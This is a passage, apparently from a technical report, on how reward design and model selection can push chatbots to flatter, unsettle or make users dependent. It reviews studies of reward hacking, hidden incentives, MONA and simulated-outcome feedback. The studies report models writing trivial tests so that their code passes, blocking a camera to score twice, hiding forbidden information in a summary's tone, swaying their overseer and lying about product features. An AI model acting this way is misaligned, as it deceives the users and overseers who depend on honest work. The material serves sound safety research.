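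Developers also want longer horizons so that training can reward clarifying questions, as it does in UserRL. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on whole conversations with single-turn training, which can start from real exchanges between people and models. Training on whole conversations consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the user simulator was sufficiently human-like. A developer who gives up the longer horizon may therefore lose less than the argument about clarifying questions suggests, at least until simulators improve. One proposed compromise keeps the short horizon and has a judge estimate later effects when rating each reply.

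### Whole conversations and the same bad habits

A longer horizon also does not by itself fix a faulty measure of quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counsellor. A reward model scored its replies by how likely a psychologist would be to prefer them, and the researchers checked real quality with a separate test of mental-health conversations.

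With single-turn training, the reward kept rising over 200 steps, but the test score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. The trained model had picked up habits that the reward model scored too highly. It asked several questions at once, offered the patient two options, and began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which it had almost never done before training.

The researchers then trained on conversations in which the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. They hoped this might help, because the reward model could now detect that the previous reply had also begun with "Okay". Every reply in a conversation received the average score of all its replies, so an early reply could gain reward from later ones. The result was much the same as in single-turn training. Test scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and some of the same bad habits appeared, including the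 stacked questions and the choice between options.

This is good evidence that moving from single replies to conversations doesn't prevent reward hacking, but much weaker evidence about changing users. The reward came from a fixed model of psychologists' preferences, not from the patient's own satisfaction, so making the patient dependent would have raised the reward only if it happened to set up better-scoring replies. Four replies also leave little time for slow influence. Baldo and colleagues found habits that exploit the scorer, and a scorer with the same blind spots in every turn will reward the same habits over any horizon. Penalizing each habit as it appeared kept test scores high in both kinds of training.

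### Which influence pays under which reward

The table applies these arguments to a chatbot. It assumes that the session reward is conversation length and the retention reward covers visits over several weeks. The entries are inferences about incentives, not measurements, and "pays" means only that the behaviour raises the reward.

| Kind of influence | Single-turn rating | Session reward | Retention reward |
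|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with what the user already believes | Pays if the user likes agreement | Pays if the user talks for longer | Pays if the user comes back for more |
| Lying about something the user can't yet check | Pays | Pays if it keeps the user talking and the truth stays hidden | Loses reward if the user finds out and leaves |
| Promising more than the next reply delivers | Pays if the promise impresses | Pays mainly near the end, before disappointment sets in | Loses reward if the user stops trusting the chatbot |
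| Verbal habits that a reward model overrates | Pays | No gain, unless the reward also includes those scores | No gain, unless users happen to like them |
| Unsettling the user so that she seeks reassurance | No credit for her later messages | Pays through the extra messages | Pays if the worry brings her back |
| Convincing her over weeks that she can't manage alone | No credit for the eventual change | Little or no credit, because each session counts separately | Pays if the window includes the later visits |
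| Teaching her to manage without the chatbot | Pays if she likes the lesson | Loses reward if she finishes sooner | Loses reward once she no longer needs to return |

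## How choosing between models can bring back an incentive that training left out

Single-turn training doesn't reward a chatbot for convincing someone over several weeks that she can't manage alone. But developers often train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in tests. If one test measures how many people come back, a version that happens to make people dependent can be chosen, even though its training never rewarded dependence. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues used small simulations to study how a selection step like this can undo the effect of myopic training.

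### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

They separate three claims that are easy to confuse when someone says that a system "has an incentive":

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's measured performance.
- It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

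A news site might score its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy would rise if the least predictable readers left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. This incentive is hidden from a myopic recommender, which is not rewarded for affecting who visits tomorrow. If the site runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the most accurate, it will favour one whose unpredictable readers have left, which reveals the incentive. The chosen recommender still might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles put those readers off.

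Developers routinely hide incentives from the programs they train. A program that learns from examples would score better if it could memorise the answers to its final test, so developers keep the test data away from it. Many also train on old logs, which prevents a learner from seeing the effects of its own choices. Krueger and colleagues consider this approach fragile, because a developer who doesn't know that the training method is hiding an incentive might reveal it with a change that looks harmless.

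It is hard to check whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner that doesn't pursue it may just be too weak or unlucky. The researchers therefore built two "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks of a single property. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue the incentive if the training method reveals it.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of their experiments was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced as a way to tune hyperparameters. These are settings that ordinary training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. The version in the 2020 experiments works as follows:

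1. Start several learners with different random weights and learning rates.
2. Train each learner separately for a fixed number of steps, T, called the interval.
3. Measure each learner's performance.
4. Replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights and hyperparameters.
5. Change the hyperparameters slightly at random and go back to step 2.

Many tuning methods choose only hyperparameters, which affect a model's behaviour indirectly. Step 4 also copies the weights, so any behaviour that helped a learner score well spreads directly to other learners, even if it arose by accident.

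The measure in step 3 can also differ from the one that training optimises. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers often care about something that ordinary training cannot optimise directly. In their translation experiments, for example, they selected on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. In the same way, an outer loop can select for later effects that each learner's own training ignores.

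### A game against one's past self

In the first unit test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward also depends on its previous choice, which it cannot observe.

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting adds 1/2 to its current reward but lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, one that always defects averages −1/2, and one that alternates averages −1/4. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives up 1/2 now for a discounted gain of γ at the next step, so it is better only if γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, which should make the learner defect.

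The terms "cooperate" and "defect" come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here, cooperating means giving up reward now to reach a state that gives more reward later. A chatbot does this if it gives a less useful answer today that makes the user more dependent next week. If a developer sets γ to 0 to rule out this behavior, a learner that cooperates fails the test, even though it gets more reward in the long run, because it shows that the setting didn't work.

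Each learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. A basic reinforcement-learning method made better-rewarded choices more likely. Without an outer loop, these learners almost always defected and so passed the test.

Population-based training changes this because it compares learners by their reward at the last step of each interval. By then, a habitual cooperator is earning 0 and a habitual defector −1/2, so it copies the cooperator. Selection therefore keeps replacing learners that have settled into defection, even though ordinary training still pushes every learner towards it.

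This explanation requires each learner to have time to form a habit before selection, but Krueger and colleagues saw cooperation even when selection followed every step. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one, here called A, switches to defecting. The example has no ordinary training, and copying one learner over another replaces the second learner's policy without changing what happened in its place on the previous round.

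| Round | A | B | Other three | Replacement after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a copy of B, which changes nothing |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a copy of a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a copy of a cooperator again |
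| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a copy of a cooperator |

The paper describes the first two rounds and says that the cycle then repeats. But if the same rules continue, both defectors are losing by the third round, and all five learners are cooperators again after the fifth. A learner gains from defecting only in a place where someone has just cooperated, so the gain soon disappears.

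The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Selection over large populations at short intervals often produced mostly cooperative behaviour. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to select, and large populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can then copy. Both conditions were necessary, so the result may apply less to companies that choose among a few versions every few weeks.

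### Failure without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why selection encourages cooperation. Selection may reward results over a longer period than training does, or it may exploit the fact that a learner cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. They looked for a method with only one of these properties.

For the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the policy to maximise total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as one would expect if the longer period caused it.

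For the second, they used Q-learning with γ at 0 and no outer loop. The learner estimates the immediate reward for each choice from past experience. It usually takes the choice with the higher estimate, but 10% of the time it chooses at random. If it had cooperated and defected equally often on the previous step, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect.

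The learner's own behavior determines which previous choice affects each reward. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 1/2, which raises the estimated value of defecting. Once it switches to defecting, every defection after the first earns −1/2, which lowers that estimate until cooperating looks just as good. In the runs that failed, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. The learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the first five runs, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

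This result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, only ten failed. To get any failures, the researchers had to give the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and start it in the state that follows cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect. Still, the failures show that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour when a learner can't observe the state it has created. A chatbot that usually flatters its users could have the same problem. Most of its ratings would come from people already used to flattery, so flattery might look better than it would with new users.

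### A prediction test

The second unit test is a supervised learning task. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, target 1 and target 2, both centred on 0, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess for each is therefore 0. But whenever the learner's prediction for target 2 is above 0.5, target 1 is always exactly 0 at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

Suppose both targets normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. If the learner always predicts just over 0.5 for target 2, its error on that target rises from 1 to about 1.25, but its error on target 1 falls from 1 to 0. The total drops to about 1.25, although the learner has become worse at predicting target 2 and no better at predicting target 1. This strategy lowers the total error whenever target 1's normal variance is above 0.25.

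Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, so it pulls the prediction for target 2 towards 0. Learners trained this way passed the test. With population-based training and a large population, learners often made the bad prediction that made the next step easier, even though ordinary training still used only the present error. A recommender would do something similar if it made a poor recommendation today that left its readers easier to predict tomorrow.

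### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each step goes as follows:

1. A reader arrives, more often from the types that are more loyal to the site.
2. A small neural network predicts which type of article the reader will click on, and the site puts an article at the top of the page accordingly.
3. The reader clicks on an article according to their interests.
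4. Loyalty among readers of that type changes in proportion to their interest in the top article.
5. Their interest in the top article's topic grows, and their other interests shrink in proportion.

Step 4 produces covariate shift (a change in who visits), and step 5 produces concept shift (a change in what the same readers click on). The experiment tests whether selection among recommenders makes these effects stronger. It can't show that real recommenders cause them, because the researchers built both effects into the simulation.

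The researchers ran 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the same initial readers. Every ten steps in one condition, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate, without changing the hyperparameters. The researchers ran 20 trials with this selection and repeated each without it, from the same random starting point.

With selection, accuracy rose faster and further. Readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site.

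More accurate recommenders might change readers faster simply because showing people what they like makes them more loyal, so the researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Selection was associated with more shift only above 60% accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate skill from influence, because readers are easier to predict when most are of one type, so some of the accuracy comes from the shift itself. The pattern also required a roughly even mix of readers at the start and required loyalty to change faster than interests.

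### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that they can't benefit from changes they made earlier. With N learners and N copies, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If N is greater than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

In the repeated game, whether selection favors a learner that always cooperates or one that always defects depends on whether they swap environments. If each stays in its own environment, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns −1/2, so selection keeps the cooperator. If they swap after every step, the cooperator always acts where the defector has just defected and earns −1, while the defector acts where the cooperator has just cooperated and earns 1/2. Cooperating now lowers the cooperator's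 own reward and raises the defector's, so selection removes the cooperator.

Context swapping brought undesired behaviour close to the level of ordinary training in both unit tests and prevented the Q-learning failures. The exception was the repeated game with ten learners and selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news site, swapping recommenders between groups of readers had no clear effect on how fast or how far readers changed under selection. There were enough learners for swapping, since 20 is more than the selection interval of ten. Krueger and colleagues attribute the result to the 20 groups of readers, which start out the same but drift apart, so the best recommendation for one group may be wrong for another. Without selection, swapping mainly made it harder for the recommenders to learn. A later rerun of this simulation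 tried a different remedy, a reward that ignores any effect a recommendation has by changing the reader.

A company could try something similar by assigning a chatbot version at random for each conversation instead of for each user. If Monday's version unsettled a user, she might get a different version on Tuesday, so her return would not reliably count in favor of Monday's version. But users differ at least as much as the simulated readers did, and a company that wants to know which version keeps users coming back would have little reason to choose a test that can't measure this.

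### Choosing which chatbot to release

Applying these results to chatbots is an inference, because Krueger and colleagues did not study them. In this comparison, the candidate versions of a chatbot are the population of learners, and a user test is the measurement in step 3. Releasing the version that keeps the most users, then starting the next round from it, corresponds to copying the best learner. Even if each version trained only on ratings of single replies, the choice between versions depends on what people did over the following days.

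The length of the test then acts as a horizon. In the toy retention example, a one-week test would pick the version that made the shopkeeper uneasy, and only a test of several months would pick the version that taught her to prefer the chatbot to her friends.

*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of its character chatbots, describes a process much like this. Reinforcement learning starts from fixed, partial conversations and optimises only the next reply. Then, for every new model or promising change to the training recipe, the developers send about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and measure the results over a week. The two main measures are "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is the average share of periods in that week when a user engaged, so it rises if people come back more often. Depth is the amount of use among those who engaged at all. Because training can't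 optimise these measures directly, the developers compare their work to climbing a landscape of engagement whose shape they have to estimate.

Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch in July 2024 did better than the version they were tested against, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The developers also used such tests to choose between training methods. For example, they switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm after it raised breadth by 1.52%. Choosing training methods this way resembles how population-based training selects hyperparameters.

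These results show that selection and training together increased engagement, but not why people engaged more. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%, which is clearly better service. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could be friendliness or flattery.

The outer loop also revealed a fault in the training. A reward model preferred the twelfth version's replies to its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes the drop to training that exploited the reward model's errors. The version also overused emojis. A test on real users can therefore expose reward hacking that a reward model misses, provided the hacking makes people use the product less.

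### Return rates and GPT-4o

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times investigation behind the account of version HH, reports that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI by April 2025. Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and used tests of intelligence and safety to cut them to a handful before the user trial that HH won. The staff who warned against HH had noticed that, besides flattering users, it did too much to keep conversations going.

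The evidence that return visits influenced the choice comes from four employees who spoke to the reporters. In its own account, OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and mentions usage patterns but not return rates.

The flattery probably came from training rather than selection. The teams that examined HH afterwards concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which fits OpenAI's suspicion about the thumbs-up signal. The user test then favoured a version that was already too flattering. OpenAI rolled back to the version released in March, known internally as GG, but this did not remove the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that GG was also too flattering.

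In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, which gives testers a veto over the outer loop of choosing between models. In August, it said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal doesn't show how OpenAI chose its later models, but it gives staff a reason to prefer versions that people return to.

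### Retraining on the people who stayed

A company can also create an outer loop without comparing versions, if it keeps retraining its chatbot on feedback from current users. This, too, is an inference. Suppose 500 users like flattery and 500 dislike it, and the chatbot flatters everyone a little. Each month, half of the remaining users who dislike it leave. If all remaining users give the same number of ratings, the share of ratings from people who like flattery rises from 50% to 67% after one month and 80% after two. Each round of single-turn training then fits the chatbot more closely to the users who stayed with the previous version.

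This is weaker than selecting for retention, because no reply gets credit for driving anyone away. It can still push the chatbot towards more flattery, which drives away more of the people who would have given it low ratings.

Meta's developers also retrain on recent traffic. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a test in which using conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Their sampling rules limit some distortions. For instance, at least 10% of samples must be opening turns, and no character may account for more than 3%. But sampling from current traffic can't capture the opinions of users who have left.

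### How strong the selection is

Choosing among a few versions of a model is weak selection compared with training. Picking one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, while training on 100,000 comparisons between replies can convey up to 100,000 bits. A single choice is therefore very unlikely to produce a complicated strategy for making people dependent, but it can favour a simple trait, such as flattery, that some versions already have.

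Suppose, as an idealised example, that five candidates vary randomly in how dependent they make users, and that this trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the return rate. The highest of five random draws is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the version with the highest return rate increases the trait by about 0.3 × 1.16, or 0.35 standard deviations. Ten releases would increase it by about 3.5 standard deviations if each winner is the starting point for the next round, the new candidates vary as much as the old ones, and nothing else pushes the trait back down. The last condition is hard to meet, because each round of training also changes the model, and testers may reject versions they dislike.

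Selection pressure may also be stronger than the number of candidates would suggest. Population-based training changes hyperparameters at random, but engineers know which measures decide a release and can design versions to do well on them. If they learn that warmer replies bring people back, they can make all the next candidates warmer before testing any of them on users.

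## Short-sighted training with a judge who looks ahead

Myopic training removes the reward for slowly making a user dependent, but also the reward for teaching her something she will need next month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes a way to reward useful foresight without rewarding the dependence. Each step earns only its own reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer could be a person, a team or another model, and must judge the step without seeing what it leads to.

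### Reward hacking in one step or several

In single-step reward hacking, a system gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a flattering reply earns a thumbs up. In multi-step reward hacking, it gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In the toy retention example, the chatbot lost points at first by undermining the shopkeeper's trust in her own arithmetic, and gained points only once she kept coming back to have it checked.

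MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues see this as progress because people can usually judge a single action more reliably than a long plan. The early steps of a plan can lead to situations nobody has seen before or interfere with how people evaluate the later steps.

### A forecast instead of the outcome

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

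r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

With MONA, it learns to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval replaces the expected sum of later rewards. The training program splits each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and then runs the usual update.

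The invented scores below are for two replies to the woman with the tax form. The developer adds her rating of the reply to one point for each later visit that week, without discounting.

| Reply | Rating | Later visits | Total, ordinary training | Overseer's forecast | Total, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the form | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Unsettles her, and the overseer notices | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
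| Unsettles her, and the overseer misses it | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours unsettling her, because the extra visit outweighs the lower rating. MONA favours the explanation even if the overseer misses the harm, because the unsettling reply earns no extra reward for the visit it brings. The method can therefore prevent some reward hacking that no overseer would detect.

Single-turn feedback training already comes close to this, since raters score each reply by how good it seems. MONA explicitly adds a forecast of later usefulness to the score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. If it equals what the best possible policy would earn, the trained system is optimal, but the overseer must then already know most of the answer.

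### What the system can still gain from controlling

The main theorem applies the path test for instrumental control incentives to both methods. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state and reward lies on a path from the action to a reward that counts. With MONA, only the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval lie on such a path. Training therefore doesn't reward Monday's reply for the state the woman is in on Tuesday.

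Because the system's action affects the overseer's approval, the system can still gain by swaying the overseer within one step. In the example above, suppose dwelling on possible mistakes makes the unsettling reply look careful, and the overseer raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. The unsettling reply then scores 1.3, against 1.2 for the alternative. The stacked questions that Baldo and colleagues found in their clinical counsellor could survive for a similar reason, because a reward model overrated the replies that contained them. A developer can let the system explain its action to the overseer, which may improve the forecast but also gives the system more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

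The theorem is about incentives, so it does not guarantee good behaviour. A system could still happen to take the first step of a harmful strategy because that step also looks good at the time. The theorem also assumes that training is myopic, and setting γ to 0 did not ensure this in the 2020 experiments that led to context swapping. It does not cover cases where developers later choose between trained versions based on user retention.

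### Tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads a programming problem in plain English and works in two steps:

1. It writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the model scores them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem.
2. It writes a program. The main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

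The score for the tests served as the approval and had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn.

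After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better programs, but the version with ordinary training was already writing narrower tests. For a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string. By about 500 steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The program passed all ten tests and was eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which saved 0.016 points.

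Ordinary training earned more measured reward but did worse on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA version also tried easy tests during training but did not adopt them, because they earned no extra reward in the first step. It could still have cheated in the second step with a program that looked up the ten expected answers, but the penalty for long code discouraged this.

A task about reviewing loan applications showed a similar contrast. Ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to its later decision through the tone of a summary, and MONA avoided this.

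### A camera and two boxes

The third environment is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want the system to push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the bottom row is pointed at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The system earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per move, with a limit of 50 moves. It can score twice by blocking the camera's view with one box before pushing both into the hole. Fifty moves lose it only half a point, so pushing in the second box raises its score whenever enough moves remain.

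To produce the approval, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for the intended task and used that policy's expected future score as the forecast. They then varied the system's horizon from 1 step to 50. With a horizon of 1, which is pure MONA, the system did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common with longer horizons. When they added random errors to the forecast, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good results without reward hacking.

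They also trained small neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from their released data that ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. In another run, the network started with a policy that always hacked, and training with MONA removed that behaviour. MONA therefore works even when a system already knows how to hack, because it stops rewarding the hack.

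This is a favourable test, because the forecast came from a policy that was sure to behave well. Heath replaced the forecast with two simple classifiers that estimate the probability of intended behaviour and of hacking, and used the difference as the approval. The best run had no hacking, but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and warns that a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. One classifier also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when nobody knows what hacking looks like.

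### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the approval in the loan-review task while keeping the one-step training. They had a frozen model finish the task from each summary and used its result as that summary's approval. Multi-step reward hacking returned. The model in training learned which slants in tone would influence the frozen model, although the frozen model could not learn a code.

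In the diagram, if approval depends on what happens after an action, a path runs from the action through later events to the approval, so the system can gain by controlling those events. How much it can gain depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources, listed here from safest to least safe. The chatbot versions are inferences.

| Source of approval | What it could mean for a chatbot |
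|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | A rater approves replies that she would know how to follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be | A rater judges whether an explanation will help the user next month |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A forecasting market or another model predicts the result |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | A rater continues the conversation with a simulated user |
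| The system finishes the task in a simulation | The chatbot continues the conversation with a simulated user |
| The real outcome | The developer checks whether the user came back |

*CollabLLM* (2025) uses something like the fifth source. It scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and applying a reward to the whole conversation. If that reward were the simulated user's satisfaction, an early reply could score higher by making the user easier to satisfy.

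### A reward model fitted to return visits

Suppose a developer takes a month of logs, labels each reply by whether the user returned within a week, and fits a reward model to predict the label. The developer then trains the chatbot on single replies to maximise the prediction. This resembles MONA in that each reply gets only its own score, and nobody waits to see whether that user returns. But the score is a forecast of return visits, learned from past outcomes, and no person has judged whether users return for good reasons. The consequences described here are an inference, as Farquhar and colleagues did not study retention.

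They do describe a similar problem with prediction markets. In the loan-review task, traders might notice the hidden information in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer that the designers would object. A retention model could likewise correctly predict that a worried user will return, and so give a high score to the reply that worries her.

The effect could grow with each round of training. In this invented example, the first month's logs show that 40% of users return after a plain explanation and 45% after a reply that dwells on their possible mistakes. The first reward model learns this 5-point difference, so single-turn training makes the worrying replies more common. In the second month, a user who returns worried is more likely to get another worrying reply, so her worry lasts. The share who return after a worrying reply rises to 60%, and a new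 reward model learns a 20-point difference. The worrying replies now reinforce each other's effect on whether users return, although no training run had a horizon longer than one reply. This is policy iteration, the same process that can lengthen the horizon of a video recommender.

The first reward model would not have captured all of that gain, because its data came from a chatbot that seldom kept people worried. Freezing it would limit the problem but not remove the original 5-point incentive. The difference in the logs might also exist because the old chatbot gave more warnings to users who were already anxious. In that case, the reward model's estimate of the warnings' effect could include visits that those users would have made anyway, and training would still reinforce the warnings.

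Published systems mostly predict earlier signals. Chai's reward model predicted whether the user would send another message or two. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a Meta model that predicts whether a user will continue within ten minutes. Meta's developers found such signals noisy, so they relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. They used predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* used "Love" reactions as the label partly because they correlated most strongly with users returning over 14 days.

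Even predicting whether someone will stay in a conversation can favour the wrong reply. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) uses a simulated user to estimate, after each reply, the risk that the conversation will end. In one example, the user wishes the world would blow up. After a joking reply, the estimated risk is 0.14, and the user says life is not worth living. After a reply that asks what happened, the risk is 0.22, and the user explains that they have been working overtime all week. One example proves little, but a chatbot rewarded only for lowering this risk would learn to prefer the joke.

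### Showing evaluators what happened next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend almost the opposite of MONA. They argue that evaluators' forecasts are the weak point, because a reply can make people too optimistic about what will follow. They therefore simulate the outcome and show it to the evaluator before asking for feedback. The simulation may contain errors, but the reply cannot influence them as long as the simulation runs separately from the conversation.

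In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. Language models played the shoppers and gave the feedback for training. With immediate feedback, the shoppers' ratings rose while their purchases met their needs less and less often. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With feedback based on simulated outcomes, ratings rose and purchases met the shoppers' needs more often.

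Liang and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 people. At first, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained on simulated outcomes. After they learned whether their purchase met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for immediate feedback and 23% for simulated outcomes. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so the study tested short and fairly fixed conversations.

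Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking, as it did in the loan-review task. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep the forecasts and deal with single-step hacking by other means, such as tools that help people judge work they could not judge on their own.

Showing evaluators an outcome could reward a chatbot for changing users if that outcome depends on the user's state of mind. A television's resolution doesn't, so revealing whether it is 8K exposes a lie without rewarding any change in the buyer. But whether a woman feels she can't manage without her chatbot depends on what the chatbot has done to her. The shoppers in the experiments had fixed requirements, so the results provide little evidence about outcomes of this kind. A developer could combine the two approaches by telling evaluators whether the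 tax office accepted the form, but not whether the woman came back to the chatbot.

### What the method costs

A system trained with MONA does not learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward only roughly measures what they want, a strategy that nobody understands may be either brilliant or harmful.

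Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately. If a developer treated a whole conversation as one step, anything the chatbot did to the user during the conversation could raise the overseer's approval, and MONA would offer no protection. If each reply is one step, flattery is still a problem, which Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't solve.

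Heath suggests recommenders as an application. The difficulty is designing an approval signal that reflects real value to the user instead of engagement. A rater may be able to tell whether an explanation of a tax form is clear, but judging whether one more pottery video will be good for someone is much harder.

When the paper came out in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and should try better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Slow changes in users may meet the second condition, because they are hard to detect in ordinary logs.

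## Penalties for moving users away from a baseline

MONA shortens the horizon so that the system isn't rewarded for slowly changing a user. A developer could instead keep the long horizon, estimate how much the system changes people, and subtract a penalty for that change from the reward. Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this for recommenders in 2022. The developer uses past logs to learn how users' preferences change, simulates how a new recommender would change them, compares the result with changes considered safe, and penalizes the recommender for the difference during training.

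### Predicting preferences before release

A log records which items users saw and which they chose, but not what they wanted. The method therefore needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of the list made up of x) × exp(β u·x)

Here u is the user's preferences and x is the item's features, both written as lists of numbers. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives u·x, the item's value to the user. β sets how consistently users pick what they like. When β is 0, they pick at random from the items listed.

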